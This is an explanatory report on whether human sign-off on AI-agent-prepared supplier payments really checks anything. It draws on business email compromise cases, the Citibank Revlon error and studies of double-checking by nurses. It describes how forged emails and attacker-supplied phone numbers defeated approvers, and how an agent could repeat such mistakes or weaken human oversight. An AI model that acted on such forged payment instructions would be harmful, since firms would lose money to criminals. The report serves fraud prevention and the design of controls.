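# Human approval of payments initiated by AI agents: does the sign-off still check anything?

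## What does a person approve when an AI agent prepares a payment?

Most sizable companies do not let one employee both set up a payment and send it. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, prepares the payment by specifying the recipient, amount and date. One or more managers must then approve it before the bank sends the money. An approver is a person whose sign-off releases a payment that someone or something else has prepared.

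Since 2025 several software companies have sold AI agents that do the clerk's part. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task of several steps with little supervision and acts in other software to do so. A payment is agent-initiated when such a program has prepared the payee, amount and timing, whether or not a person must still approve it. Vendors often keep that approval and point to it as the safeguard. How good a safeguard it is depends first on what the approver sees, as the example of a single invoice shows.

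### The invoice with a clerk

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a manufacturer an invoice for $48,200 worth of cartons. The clerk who opens the email sees the sender's address, the wording, and any remark about a new bank account. The clerk then compares the invoice with the purchase order, which records what the firm agreed to buy and at what price, and with the warehouse's note of what arrived. Accountants call this three-way matching. If the supplier has billed for 5,000 cartons and the warehouse counted 4,600, the clerk calls someone about the difference. Finally, before the managers see anything, the clerk takes the supplier's account number from the vendor master, the firm's stored list of suppliers and their bank details.

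The clerk usually puts the payment into a batch with others due the same week. Some accounting software can check the batch's totals. According to Infor's *Options for invoice release and approval*, a firm can require the number of invoices and their amounts to match a control total before anyone can release the batch. This check will find a mistyped figure or a missing invoice, but it doesn't test whether the supplier is genuine.

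In NetSuite, according to Oracle's *Approving, Rejecting, or Editing Payment Batches*, the first manager gets an email, opens a list of pending batches, selects one and reviews its details. Approving the batch sends it to the next-level approver. The details are typically payee names, amounts, due dates and invoice numbers, often with a link to a scan of each invoice. The manager does not see the email that brought the invoice, the warehouse count or the outcome of the clerk's phone call unless they ask. The second manager sees the same screen, and also sees that a colleague has already approved the batch. After the second approval, the software sends the payment instruction to the bank.

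The managers have therefore approved the clerk's record of an invoice. They can check that the record makes sense (a familiar supplier, a plausible amount, no duplicate), and they can fetch the evidence behind it if they have time and think to do so. Some firms also separate invoice approval from payment approval, which Infor's software offers as separate options. Whoever ordered the cartons can then confirm the bill, and someone in finance can release the money. They vouch for different facts, and it is possible that neither has looked at the bank account number.

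### The invoice with an agent

When an agent replaces the clerk, the email arrives in a mailbox that only the software reads. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and does the matching. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, reports in *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* that the agent can also confirm that earlier approvals are complete, check the payment terms, look for an early-payment discount and place the invoice in a batch, all before a person looks. It can pass discrepancies to a person. In the system that Tipalti's *AI in Accounts Payable* describes, an invoice continues through the workflow if it fits the rules and the software has read it with high confidence, while a doubtful one goes to a reviewer. The software therefore also sorts invoices by whether they look doubtful.

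The agent may also choose the approver. Tipalti sells an agent that learns from past approvals, predicts who should approve a bill and sends that person the request "with full context". According to Tipalti's *How Finance Teams Can Implement AI Agents Without Losing Control*, a human then decides. This spares staff much of the work of chasing approvals, but the system that prepares the payment now also assembles the context in which the approver judges it.

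The manager's approval screen may look almost the same when an agent prepares the payment. It still shows the payee, amount and date, perhaps with a mark to show that the invoice matched its order. But no person has read the supplier's email. When a clerk prepared the payment, the manager could ask whether anything about the email had seemed odd, and the clerk might remember. With an agent, the manager can open a log, if the product offers one, or ask the agent for an explanation, but that explanation comes from the same program the manager is checking.

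A manager may approve many payments with one decision. Coupa (2026), a seller of purchasing and payment software, reported that its batch-creation agent ran 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production, an average of 171 payments and about $1.4 million per batch. Coupa called the runs autonomous and did not mention a release step for this agent, but PYMNTS adds that "a human, or a separate system" must approve the release before money moves. One human decision may therefore cover about 171 payments, or there may be no human approver at all if a separate system approves the release.

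### What the second person is for

Dual authorization, also called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, requires at least two people to act before a payment goes out. It guards against theft by an employee, who could otherwise invent a supplier and pay it alone, and against keying errors, such as typing $482,000 instead of $48,200. It should also stop deception from outside, especially business email compromise (BEC), in which a forged or hijacked email leads honest staff to pay a criminal's account.

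The approver's role differs for each of these dangers. Requiring a second signature may be enough to deter a thief. Somebody has to compare the entry with the invoice to find a keying error. That comparison can't expose a forged invoice, because the entry matches it, so the approver needs evidence that the forger did not supply, such as a call to the supplier on a number the firm already had.

Replacing the clerk with an agent changes these risks. The agent doesn't stand to gain from theft, but anyone able to alter its instructions or data might. Misreadings replace typing errors, and forged emails still arrive, but software reads them first. Fewer people are also involved, which firms can overlook. If the rule was that one clerk and one manager must act, only the manager now does, although the workflow diagram still has two boxes. Many firms also separate the powers to order goods, edit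 supplier records and pay, so that no single employee can complete a fraud. An agent with access to email, procurement, the central accounting system and the payment rails can combine those separate controls in one identity, as PYMNTS pointed out in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026). Tipalti's answer is to require human sign-off for changes to supplier records as well as for payment release.

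In the United States, the firm will often bear the loss from a payment nobody authorized. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that state laws on commercial payment orders let a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorized it.

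Dual authorization assumes that the second person checks the payment independently. An independent check uses evidence other than what the preparer supplied, and the person making it has not been told the answer. To illustrate how much depends on this, suppose 10,000 payments come up for approval in a year and 20 of them are bad.

- The base rate is the share of all submitted payments that are bad, here 0.2%.
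- The catch rate is the share of bad payments that a check stops. A manager who stops 12 of the 20 has a catch rate of 60%.
- A false alarm is a sound payment that a check stops or questions. If the same manager also holds up 100 good payments, that makes 100 false alarms, and roughly nine in ten of the manager's interventions were unnecessary.

Eight bad payments get past this manager. A second manager who is equally good at spotting bad payments and reviews them independently will stop about five, leaving three. If the second manager signs because the first one did, all eight go out with two approvals on file.

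That second manager has given a rubber-stamp approval, a sign-off without a check that could have led to refusal. The audit trail shows it as an ordinary approval. Approval fatigue and automation bias can both lead to rubber-stamping. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests, so the ninetieth batch of the month gets less attention than the first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can affect even the first request, if the software has marked the invoice as matched and the manager checks nothing further.

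### Every payment, large payments, or a mandate

Firms can attach human approval to an agent's payments in three ways, and the person approves something different in each.

The strictest rule requires a person to approve every payment, but in practice people often approve payments in batches. A firm using Infor's batch release, for example, releases all the invoices in a batch for payment together, and can release one separately only by putting it in its own batch. Every payment can therefore have an approval without anyone having considered each one.

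Other firms set a threshold. Sage Intacct's *Approve or decline a AP supplier invoice payment request* describes a queue that sends each request to an approver according to the level of approval its amount requires. A firm can also let small payments go through without individual approval. If the threshold is $50,000, the carton invoice falls below it and no manager sees it. Departures from the usual pattern can also trigger review. PYMNTS, writing about Coupa's agent, suggests that people may come to handle only these cases, such as a supplier that suddenly changes its bank account, an unusually large invoice or a payee the firm has never paid before.

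The third arrangement is a mandate, an advance approval that lets an agent pay within stated limits on payee, amount, purpose and time. For the cartons, it might allow up to $50,000 a month to this one supplier, against matched orders, to the account on file, until the end of the year. The manager approves this rule before any invoice exists. Goodwin's lawyers advise providers to specify the type of transaction, the amounts, the permitted merchants and the timing, to state how much discretion the agent has over anything else, and to let the user withdraw the authority easily. The difficulty is what the instructions leave out, as in their example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

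Mandates can be combined with case-by-case approval. Goodwin recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual. A firm can also limit the damage with a budget. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by Freshfields, another law firm, describes pre-funded wallets from which an agent can spend up to a cap without anyone approving individual transactions. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps a tamper-resistant record of what a person authorized an agent to do, which will help settle disputes about the mandate but cannot show whether an invoice was fraudulent.

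### How many payments agents prepare today

There is no reliable figure for the share of payments that agents initiate. For company payments there is not even a good estimate, and the available surveys measure only related things.

*Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, July 2026) reported that 67% of finance teams use AI in accounts payable, but this includes AI of any kind, even software that only reads invoices. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reported that in October 5% of finance teams used agentic AI to manage cash flow, down from 6% a year earlier, while the share using generative AI for it rose from 16% to 80%. Managing cash flow overlaps with paying suppliers but is a different job, so the 5% is at best a rough indication of agent use in payments. The figures do suggest that finance teams have been more willing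 to take advice from AI than to let it act. PYMNTS Intelligence's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025) found that most chief financial officers were not yet ready to let agentic AI initiate payments on its own.

The consultant Jagdeep Sahota made a similar point in June 2026, on a panel recorded in Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026). He advised against letting a model decide on its own to move money "just yet", and gave the example that a single misdirected payment could damage a firm's reputation.

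The products have moved faster than this caution suggests. More than 450 customers use Coupa's agents of all kinds in production, though CFOtech attributes the 2,395 payments to just one of them. SAP offers an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails, "triggering payments", and another that supplies risk insights, according to SAP's *AUTONOMOUS FINANCE*. PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing* reported that Ramp announced agents in October 2025 that automate invoice coding, invoice approval and payment processing, so software can do some of the approving too. There is no common standard for the human step. Tipalti says release requires a person, but it also describes control as "a setting", with finance teams choosing the thresholds. In Coupa's case, PYMNTS allows for a person or another system.

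Visa expects consumer adoption to follow four steps, according to Munday (2026) in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*: agents recommend products, then make payments that the user verifies, then pay under preset rules, and finally run whole chains of payments with other agents. Most activity is still near the start of that path. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an April note for the International Monetary Fund, described adoption as early and limited, with humans typically still reviewing and finalizing purchases. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that consumers shop with AI but do not yet hand agents control of payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). However, Goodwin's lawyers write of agents that already book flights, renew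 subscriptions and buy gifts without anyone reviewing the particular transaction.

The only estimate of scale comes second-hand from Hobart-Williams (2026), who reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that in July Mastercard cited research putting agent-mediated purchases at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. If both figures are right, the average agent-mediated purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. "Mediated" may also include sales where the agent only found the product. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. It expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first applications to see substantial commercial use.

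Experience with shoppers will only partly apply to those invoices, because a shopper who confirms an agent's purchase knows what they wanted and will notice if the wrong thing arrives. The manager who releases $48,200 for cartons probably did not order them and may never see them.

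## How have fraudulent payments passed human approvers?

Court opinions and regulators' reports describe how criminals deceived managers into approving fraudulent payments before AI agents prepared any. A person prepared the payment in every case below, so the evidence applies only partly to payments initiated by agents. It applies best to the approver's work, which has changed less than the work of preparing payments.

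### What the loss figures count

Victims reported about $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise (BEC) for 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They filed 24,768 BEC complaints, with an average loss of about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more in total. In 2024, victims filed 21,442 BEC complaints and reported $2.77 billion in losses.

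Some of those victims had no approver, because the FBI counts individuals as well as businesses. In one of its BEC cases from March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI does not publish how many people approved each payment made by a business.

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a professional body for the treasury staff who manage firms' cash and bank accounts, surveyed 465 of them in January 2026. AFP (2026) reported that business email compromise (BEC) affected 74% of organizations in 2025, a figure that seems to include failed attempts. The base for this percentage is unclear. AFP's press release, *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), gives it as a share of all organizations, but the survey's chart of attack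 types, which shows nearly the same figure, covers only the 76% of organizations that experienced payments fraud. If the chart has the right base, BEC affected about 56% of all organizations.

In the survey, 94% of organizations require senior managers to sign off on transactions above a certain amount. 52% rate this "very effective" against BEC, and another 32% rate it "effective". These ratings are the opinions of treasury staff, some of whom presumably operate the control, and nobody measured what share of fraudulent payments it caught. Among organizations that experienced payments fraud, 48% of those with annual revenue under $1 billion lost money, as did 66% of the larger ones. Because the sign-off rule is so common, most of the organizations that lost money must have had it. But the payments they lost may have been too small to need a sign-off, or may have been forged checks that no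 manager saw.

To learn what happened at the approval step, one has to turn to individual cases. The documented ones fail in three ways, and a single case can combine them:

- Staff skipped the approval rule.
- Staff followed the rule, but every approver relied on the same forged message.
- Someone tried to verify the request, but through a channel the criminal controlled.

### When staff skip the rule

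In October 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million in total to business email compromise (BEC). Each had lost at least $1 million and two had lost more than $30 million, according to passages of the report quoted by First Reference, a compliance blog. One company lost more than $45 million after sending 14 wires over several weeks at the request of a fake executive.

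The deceptions were fairly crude. *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, by Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues at Sullivan & Cromwell, describes emails in which someone posing as an executive told finance staff to work with an outside lawyer on an urgent, confidential foreign transaction. The recipients were typically mid-level employees who rarely dealt with that executive and would not normally have handled such a deal. Some of the emails falsely implied that the SEC itself was supervising the transaction. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC says Cyber Breach may be Violation of Internal Controls* (2018) adds that many of the emails contained grammatical errors.

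The companies had rules that should have stopped at least some of these payments, including levels of authorization for payment requests, management approval for outgoing wires, and verification of changes to supplier data. But according to Shearman & Sterling, staff took the rules to mean that an email alone was enough to justify a large wire or a new bank account. Kramer Levin's *SEC Report Warns of Potential Internal Controls Enforcement Actions* notes that two of the employees who disregarded or misread the procedures were executives.

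The SEC's report, Release No. 34-84429, gives two examples that directly involve approval. At one company, the accounting employee who received the forged emails did not follow the dual-authorization rule for wires and told unqualified subordinates to approve the transfers. At another, an accounting employee misread the table of approval limits and used approval authority that belonged to the chief financial officer.

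No qualified second person examined the payment in either example. The first company's wires had more than one name on them, and an auditor reading the record afterwards might have seen nothing wrong. But the extra sign-offs were rubber-stamp approvals from subordinates whose boss had told them to sign. They were poorly placed to refuse and were not qualified to judge the wires. The second company's payment went ahead without the approval it needed.

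A company can also have a sound rule but fail to check that staff follow it. Equiniti, a firm that keeps shareholder records for other companies, warned its staff about fraudulent wire requests and told them always to phone the client before acting on an emailed request. According to Radical Compliance's *More Lessons on Cyber Control Failures* (2024), the firm did not confirm that employees had read the warning or were making the calls.

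Payment software can prevent the simplest form of skipped approval by refusing to release money until two user accounts have approved. This works the same whether a clerk or an agent prepared the payment. But the software can't detect whether the second approver is free to refuse. An agent that chooses where to send approval requests may make this worse. In a firm where subordinates habitually sign for their boss, an agent that learns from past approvals, as Tipalti's does, could start sending the requests to the subordinates.

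### When every approver relies on the same message

Staff at Medidata, which sells software for clinical trials, followed the procedure. In the summer of 2014, the company told its finance staff that it might make an acquisition and that they should be ready to help with large transactions at short notice. *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (2017), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes in detail what followed.

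On September 16, Alicia Evans, who processed travel and entertainment expenses in accounts payable at Medidata, received an email that appeared to come from the company's president. It said that an acquisition was nearly final and strictly confidential, and that a lawyer named Michael Meyer would contact her. A man calling himself Meyer phoned the same day and demanded a wire transfer. Evans said she needed an email from the president requesting it, and approval from Ho Chin, a vice president, and Josh Schwartz, the director of revenue.

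Evans was right to insist, but her answer also told the criminal which people he had to deceive. All three employees then received a group email, again apparently from the president, saying that Evans would file the wire and that the other two should approve it. Evans entered the bank details Meyer had given her into Chase Bank's online system. Chin and Schwartz logged on and approved the wire, and $4,770,226 went to the criminal's account.

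An email carries two sender addresses, one for the mail servers, like the return address on an envelope, and one inside the message for the reader. The criminal put the president's address inside the forged message. Medidata used Gmail, which matched that address to the president's profile and displayed his name and photograph.

When Chin and Schwartz opened the bank's system, they found a payment that matched an email they had already received. The match did not show that the payment was legitimate, because the criminal had supplied both the email and the bank details. Their two approvals were not independent checks, and a third manager working from the same email would have added very little.

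Two days later Meyer asked for a second transfer. Evans entered it and Schwartz approved it. But Chin thought the address in the "Reply To" field, which determines where a reply goes, looked suspicious. He spoke to Evans, and she wrote a new email to the president instead of replying to the old one. The president said he had not requested either transfer.

The same rule, with the same approvers, failed on a Tuesday and worked that Thursday. The court did not record why Chin noticed the reply address the second time. He was able to because the criminal had emailed him directly and he could speak to the colleague who had prepared the payment. A manager who sees only an agent's approval screen can't see the email and has no such colleague to ask. But an agent can compare the visible sender with the reply address on every message it reads. That would be an improvement on 2014, provided someone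 has set the agent up to do it and a mismatch holds the payment.

Mississippi Silicon, a manufacturer of silicon metal, required three people to authorize a large transfer. In October 2017 its chief financial officer, John Lalley, received an email from a regular supplier, Energoprom, with a new bank account for future payments. Attached was a letter on the supplier's letterhead with an executive's signature. The email also contained earlier correspondence between Lalley and the supplier about invoices and shipments. The criminals had apparently gained access to the company's email system, where they could read messages and alter them, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Mississippi Silicon Holdings, L.L.C. v. Axis Insurance Company* (2021). (The Fifth Circuit is a US federal appeals court.)

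The company then sent two wires, of $250,030 and $775,851, and followed every step of its procedure for both. Lalley initiated each transfer in the online banking system, another employee confirmed it on the bank's website, and the chief operating officer authorized it by phone with a bank representative. The company discovered the fraud in December, when Energoprom called about payments it had not received.

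The call let the bank confirm that the chief operating officer wanted the money to go out, but not that the account belonged to Energoprom, because neither person on the line had evidence of that from the supplier. The court did not record what the second employee and the chief operating officer had seen. If they relied on Lalley, as seems likely, all three authorizations depended on his reading of one email. Colleagues may also have been slow to question a payment he had set up, because he was the company's senior finance officer.

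A forged message can gain credibility as it moves through a company. Downes and colleagues explain that in the supplier frauds the SEC investigated, criminals sent false bank details to procurement staff, who passed them on, so the accounting staff in charge of supplier data received them from a colleague. Something similar can happen when an agent reads the email. The manager then sees the account number as a field in the company's own software, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger.

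A respondent to the AFP survey described a recent case in which a criminal took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the firm processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". The criminal also asked for a change of bank account, and staff entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it.

### When the check reaches the criminal

Apache, an oil producer based in Houston, tried to verify a request to change the account it used to pay a supplier. In March 2013 a woman phoned an Apache employee in Scotland, said she represented the supplier, Petrofac, and asked for the change. The employee told her that Apache needed a formal request on Petrofac letterhead. A week later one arrived, attached to an email from an address at petrofacltd.com instead of Petrofac's real domain, petrofac.com.

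The letter included both the old and the new bank details. An Apache employee called the phone number on the letterhead, and the person who answered confirmed the change. A different employee then approved and implemented it, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016). A week later, Apache was paying Petrofac's invoices into the criminals' account. Within a month, Apache learned that Petrofac had not received £4.3 million, about $7 million at the time. Apache recovered much of the money and put its remaining loss at about £1.5 million.

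Apache had asked for a letter and for confirmation by phone, and the criminals supplied both. The employee who approved the change could see, or learn by asking, that a colleague had completed a verification call. This looked like better evidence than the Medidata managers had, but it was just as worthless because the phone number came from the same letter as the account number. The judges had little doubt that calling a number already in Apache's records would have exposed the fraud.

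Later approvers had little chance of finding the problem. Petrofac had sent those invoices itself, and Apache owed the money. Staff who compared the invoices with orders and deliveries would have found that everything matched. Only the account number was false, and by then it was in Apache's own records. Approvers of an agent's payments face the same difficulty if someone has already corrupted the vendor master, even if the agent does three-way matching.

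An agent could also repeat the mistake with the phone number. If it is told to contact the supplier before changing bank details, it might use the nearest contact details, which are in the message requesting the change. The approval screen might then show the new account as verified. To judge whether that verification was reliable, the manager would have to ask which number or address the agent had used.

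Staff still make this error. Another respondent told AFP that a fraudster posed as a client and emailed the firm new bank details, and accounts payable called the number in the email to confirm them. By luck, the firm's system failed to save the change correctly, so the first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the firm sent a wire, which came back because the fraudster's account could not accept wires. Staff spoke to the real client only after that, and the firm lost nothing.

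The Medidata fraud partly belongs here too. Evans asked a stranger on the phone for an email from the president, and the criminal supplied one.

In the best-known recent case, criminals used a fake video call to deceive an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, and at first suspected a scam. But the employee then joined a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's faces and voices. The employee went on to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth about HK$200 million ($25 million). Hong Kong police described the fraud in February 2024, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

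Seeing and hearing several colleagues would have satisfied most people in 2024, but the criminals had arranged the call, just as the criminals in the Apache case had chosen the phone number. The case therefore shows that criminals can defeat a careful employee's attempt at verification. It is often cited as a failure of payment approval in general, but it can't be counted as a failure of dual authorization, because the public accounts follow a single employee and leave open whether a second person had to approve the transfers.

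Deepfakes also remain an uncommon source of payments fraud. In the AFP survey, 7% of organizations that experienced payments fraud named a deepfake attempt as a source, while 70% named BEC or another fraudulent email.

### Who noticed

Chin is the only approver in these cases who is known to have raised the alarm. In the other cases, the warning usually came late and from outside the company. Energoprom called about two months after the forged email. One of the SEC's nine companies lost $45 million before a foreign bank's alert ended the fraud. Another paid eight invoices worth $1.5 million over several months, until the real supplier complained that its bills were overdue, according to First Reference.

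The outcome of an April 2025 case depended even more on luck. A city government office in Oregon fell victim to BEC and wired more than $6 million to a criminal's account. The FBI team that helps banks freeze stolen money found in its records that the same account had received the Missouri home buyer's $1.3 million a month earlier. The receiving bank had frozen the account after that complaint, so it asked the city's bank to confirm the wire instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the money.

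The FBI's account leaves out who at the city office approved the wire and whether a second person had to. It would be surprising if one employee could send $6 million of public money alone. Whatever approval there was did not stop the wire, and the city was rescued because an earlier victim had complained quickly.

Across all types of fraud, the FBI team acted on 3,900 incidents in 2025 and helped freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. But the team can freeze money only if someone notices the fraud in time. If an agent pays invoices sooner, for example to collect early-payment discounts, the supplier won't notice the missing payment any sooner, so more money may reach a false account before the supplier complains.

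### The frauds that approvers stopped

These cases are public because companies lost money, or nearly did. The SEC chose to investigate companies that had each lost at least $1 million. The court opinions come from disputes in which an insurer refused to cover a company's large loss in full. When an approver refuses a fraudulent payment, there is usually no claim or lawsuit, and the firm may not even file a complaint with the FBI. Chin refused Medidata's second transfer after noticing the reply address, but his refusal is on record only because he had approved the first transfer two days earlier.

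The cases can therefore show how approvers fail, but not how often. The closest figure to a catch rate is AFP's statement that 20 of every 100 fraud attempts succeed. AFP's summary does not explain how it arrived at this figure or what stopped the other 80. Email filters may have blocked some, and clerks, approvers or banks may have caught others. The court cases would look the same whether approvers had stopped 5 of those 80 attempts or 75.

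Organizations in the survey most often credited their treasury department with discovering fraud, with 83% naming it for attempted fraud and 55% for actual fraud. Treasury staff often release payments, which gives them a chance to stop fraud, but they also monitor the company's bank accounts, so they may have found many of these frauds after the money had gone.

The court opinions also leave out much about the approvers who failed. The judges had to decide whether an insurance policy covered the loss, so it mattered that employees had authorized the payment, but much less how carefully they had looked at it. In the Apache case, neither side had taken depositions (sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial). In the Medidata case, employees testified, which is why Chin's suspicion is on record, but the opinion does not show whether Schwartz read the emails closely and believed them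 or approved both transfers with barely a glance.

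## Why do two or three approvers miss the same error?

In August 2020 Citibank sent lenders about $894 million that it had meant to keep, after three people had reviewed the transaction. The reviewers shared a mistaken belief about their own software. No criminal was involved, unlike at Medidata and Mississippi Silicon, where the approvers had relied on a forged message.

### Three reviewers and three fields

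Citibank was the agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On August 11 it intended to pay them $7.8 million in interest, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer*. The loan itself was not due until 2023. The error is unusually well documented because the bank sued to get its money back. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan set out the facts in February 2021, after a trial.

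The bank's loan software had no easy way to make this interest payment alone, so staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account so that only the interest left the bank. Lowenstein's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's commentary, describes the screen. The user had directed the "PRINCIPAL" field to an internal account, which looks like the right instruction. To keep the money in the bank, the user also needed to select two other fields, "FRONT" and "FUND".

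By Furman's findings, the review went like this:

1. A contractor entered the transaction and set only the principal field.
2. A second contractor checked the entry, also believing that one field was enough. The checker then emailed a Citibank manager for final approval and noted in the email that the principal was set to go to the internal account.
3. The manager held the same belief, and replied that the entry looked good and that the principal was going to the internal account.
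4. When the checker went to release the payment, the software warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning gave no amount. Some money was supposed to leave, so the checker continued.

The bank found the error the next morning during a routine reconciliation, in which staff compare the money that moved with the money that should have moved.

All three reviewers checked the screen against the same wrong rule, so a more attentive reviewer who believed that rule would still have approved the entry. The email made disagreement even less likely because it gave the manager the conclusion along with the request. Showing the total about to leave the bank might have stopped the payment at any step, since that total was more than a hundred times the interest due. The reconciliation revealed the error because it used the actual movement of money, which did not depend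 on what anyone believed about the fields.

According to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*, some lenders returned about $385 million, but others kept more than $500 million. Furman ruled that the second group could keep the money. An appeals court reversed his judgment in September 2022 because the debt was not yet due and the lenders had been on notice of a mistake. The appeal was about who should have the money, and it did not change the account of how three reviewers missed the error.

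In April 2024, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Estrada (2025) in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second employee assigned to check the transaction before it was processed. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

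Citi did not confirm the amount. It said the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, that a payment of that size could not have gone out, and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving. The case is therefore weaker evidence about payments than the Revlon one. But spotting this error took no special knowledge, because $81 trillion is far more than any bank owns. Estrada does not explain how the second employee missed it. A simple limit in the software would have caught it. In both cases, the person who found the error was looking at balances or completed transfers rather than the original entry.

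### How much a second approver adds

In the earlier example of 20 bad payments, the second manager was either fully independent or a rubber stamp. Most real pairs probably fall in between. The psychologist Cymek notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) that people who do the same check are rarely completely independent. This makes it hard to judge how much a second person adds.

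A short formula shows how much this matters. Let m be the share of bad payments that each approver misses. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one approver's misses are unrelated to the other's and 1 if both miss exactly the same payments. The share that both miss is then

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the share of bad payments that both approvers would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the additional share they both miss because their errors are correlated. For example, r = 0.5 could mean that the approvers rely on the same evidence for half of the bad payments, so they either both catch the error or both miss it, and check independently for the other half.

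| Correlation between misses (r) | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% |

With m at 20%, an independent second approver cuts missed payments from 20% to 4%. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair still misses 12%, and at 1 the second approver adds nothing. A third approver helps little if the overlap comes from shared evidence. In the half-and-half picture, three approvers miss 10.4%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 10% because every approver misses that same 10%.

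The right-hand column also accounts for diffusion of responsibility, in which people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. If sharing the job raises each approver's miss rate from 20% to 35%, two approvers with a correlation of 0.5 both miss about 24% of errors, which is more than the 20% one approver would miss alone. At this correlation, adding a second approver increases the number of missed errors once each person misses more than about 31%.

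These percentages are illustrations, because nobody has published m or r for payment approvers. Researchers in other fields have measured how much a second check adds, most extensively in hospitals.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital and recorded how the nurses made each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' medical records to find errors.

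The researchers separated independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the calculated dose and asking for agreement. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of these, but the check was primed for 92.5% and independent for only 1.0%, or 36 doses. For the other 6.5%, the check was incomplete or missing.

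The required double-checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Most of the checks were primed, and the 36 independent ones were too few to show whether independence would have helped.

Double-checks that nurses chose to make appeared to work better. Policy did not require a second nurse for the remaining 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one in 416 cases. The odds of an error were 29% lower in those cases, and the errors that did occur tended to be less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows what to look for. More careful nurses may also ask more often, which an observational study can't fully rule out. These voluntary checks are more like a manager taking an odd invoice to a colleague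 than a manager passing along the day's batch for a required second signature.

Other hospital research is similarly mixed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes*, a survey study of nurses who give chemotherapy, cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The reduction is more than a quarter but less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers who measured it doubted its clinical relevance. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2019) searched five databases for such studies. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, they found only three of good quality. One showed a significant benefit, one showed none, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule.

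Two smaller studies help explain why a second nurse can add so little. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched hospital staff treat simulated emergencies. A double-check could still have caught 29 of the errors staff made in ordering or preparing medicines, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the error, much as Citibank's checker and manager both mentioned the principal and thought it was safe. Emergencies leave little time to think, so the failure rate is probably higher than it would be in an accounts office.

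*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, traces primed checking to a rule that two registered nurses must sign. Staff were short of time and colleagues, and they used the primed check to get the second signature. The researchers called it "performative at best". Some nurses also considered another check superfluous when the patient and dose had not changed for several shifts. An approver who sees the same supplier every month could easily reason the same way, but BEC criminals send new bank details in the name of a familiar supplier.

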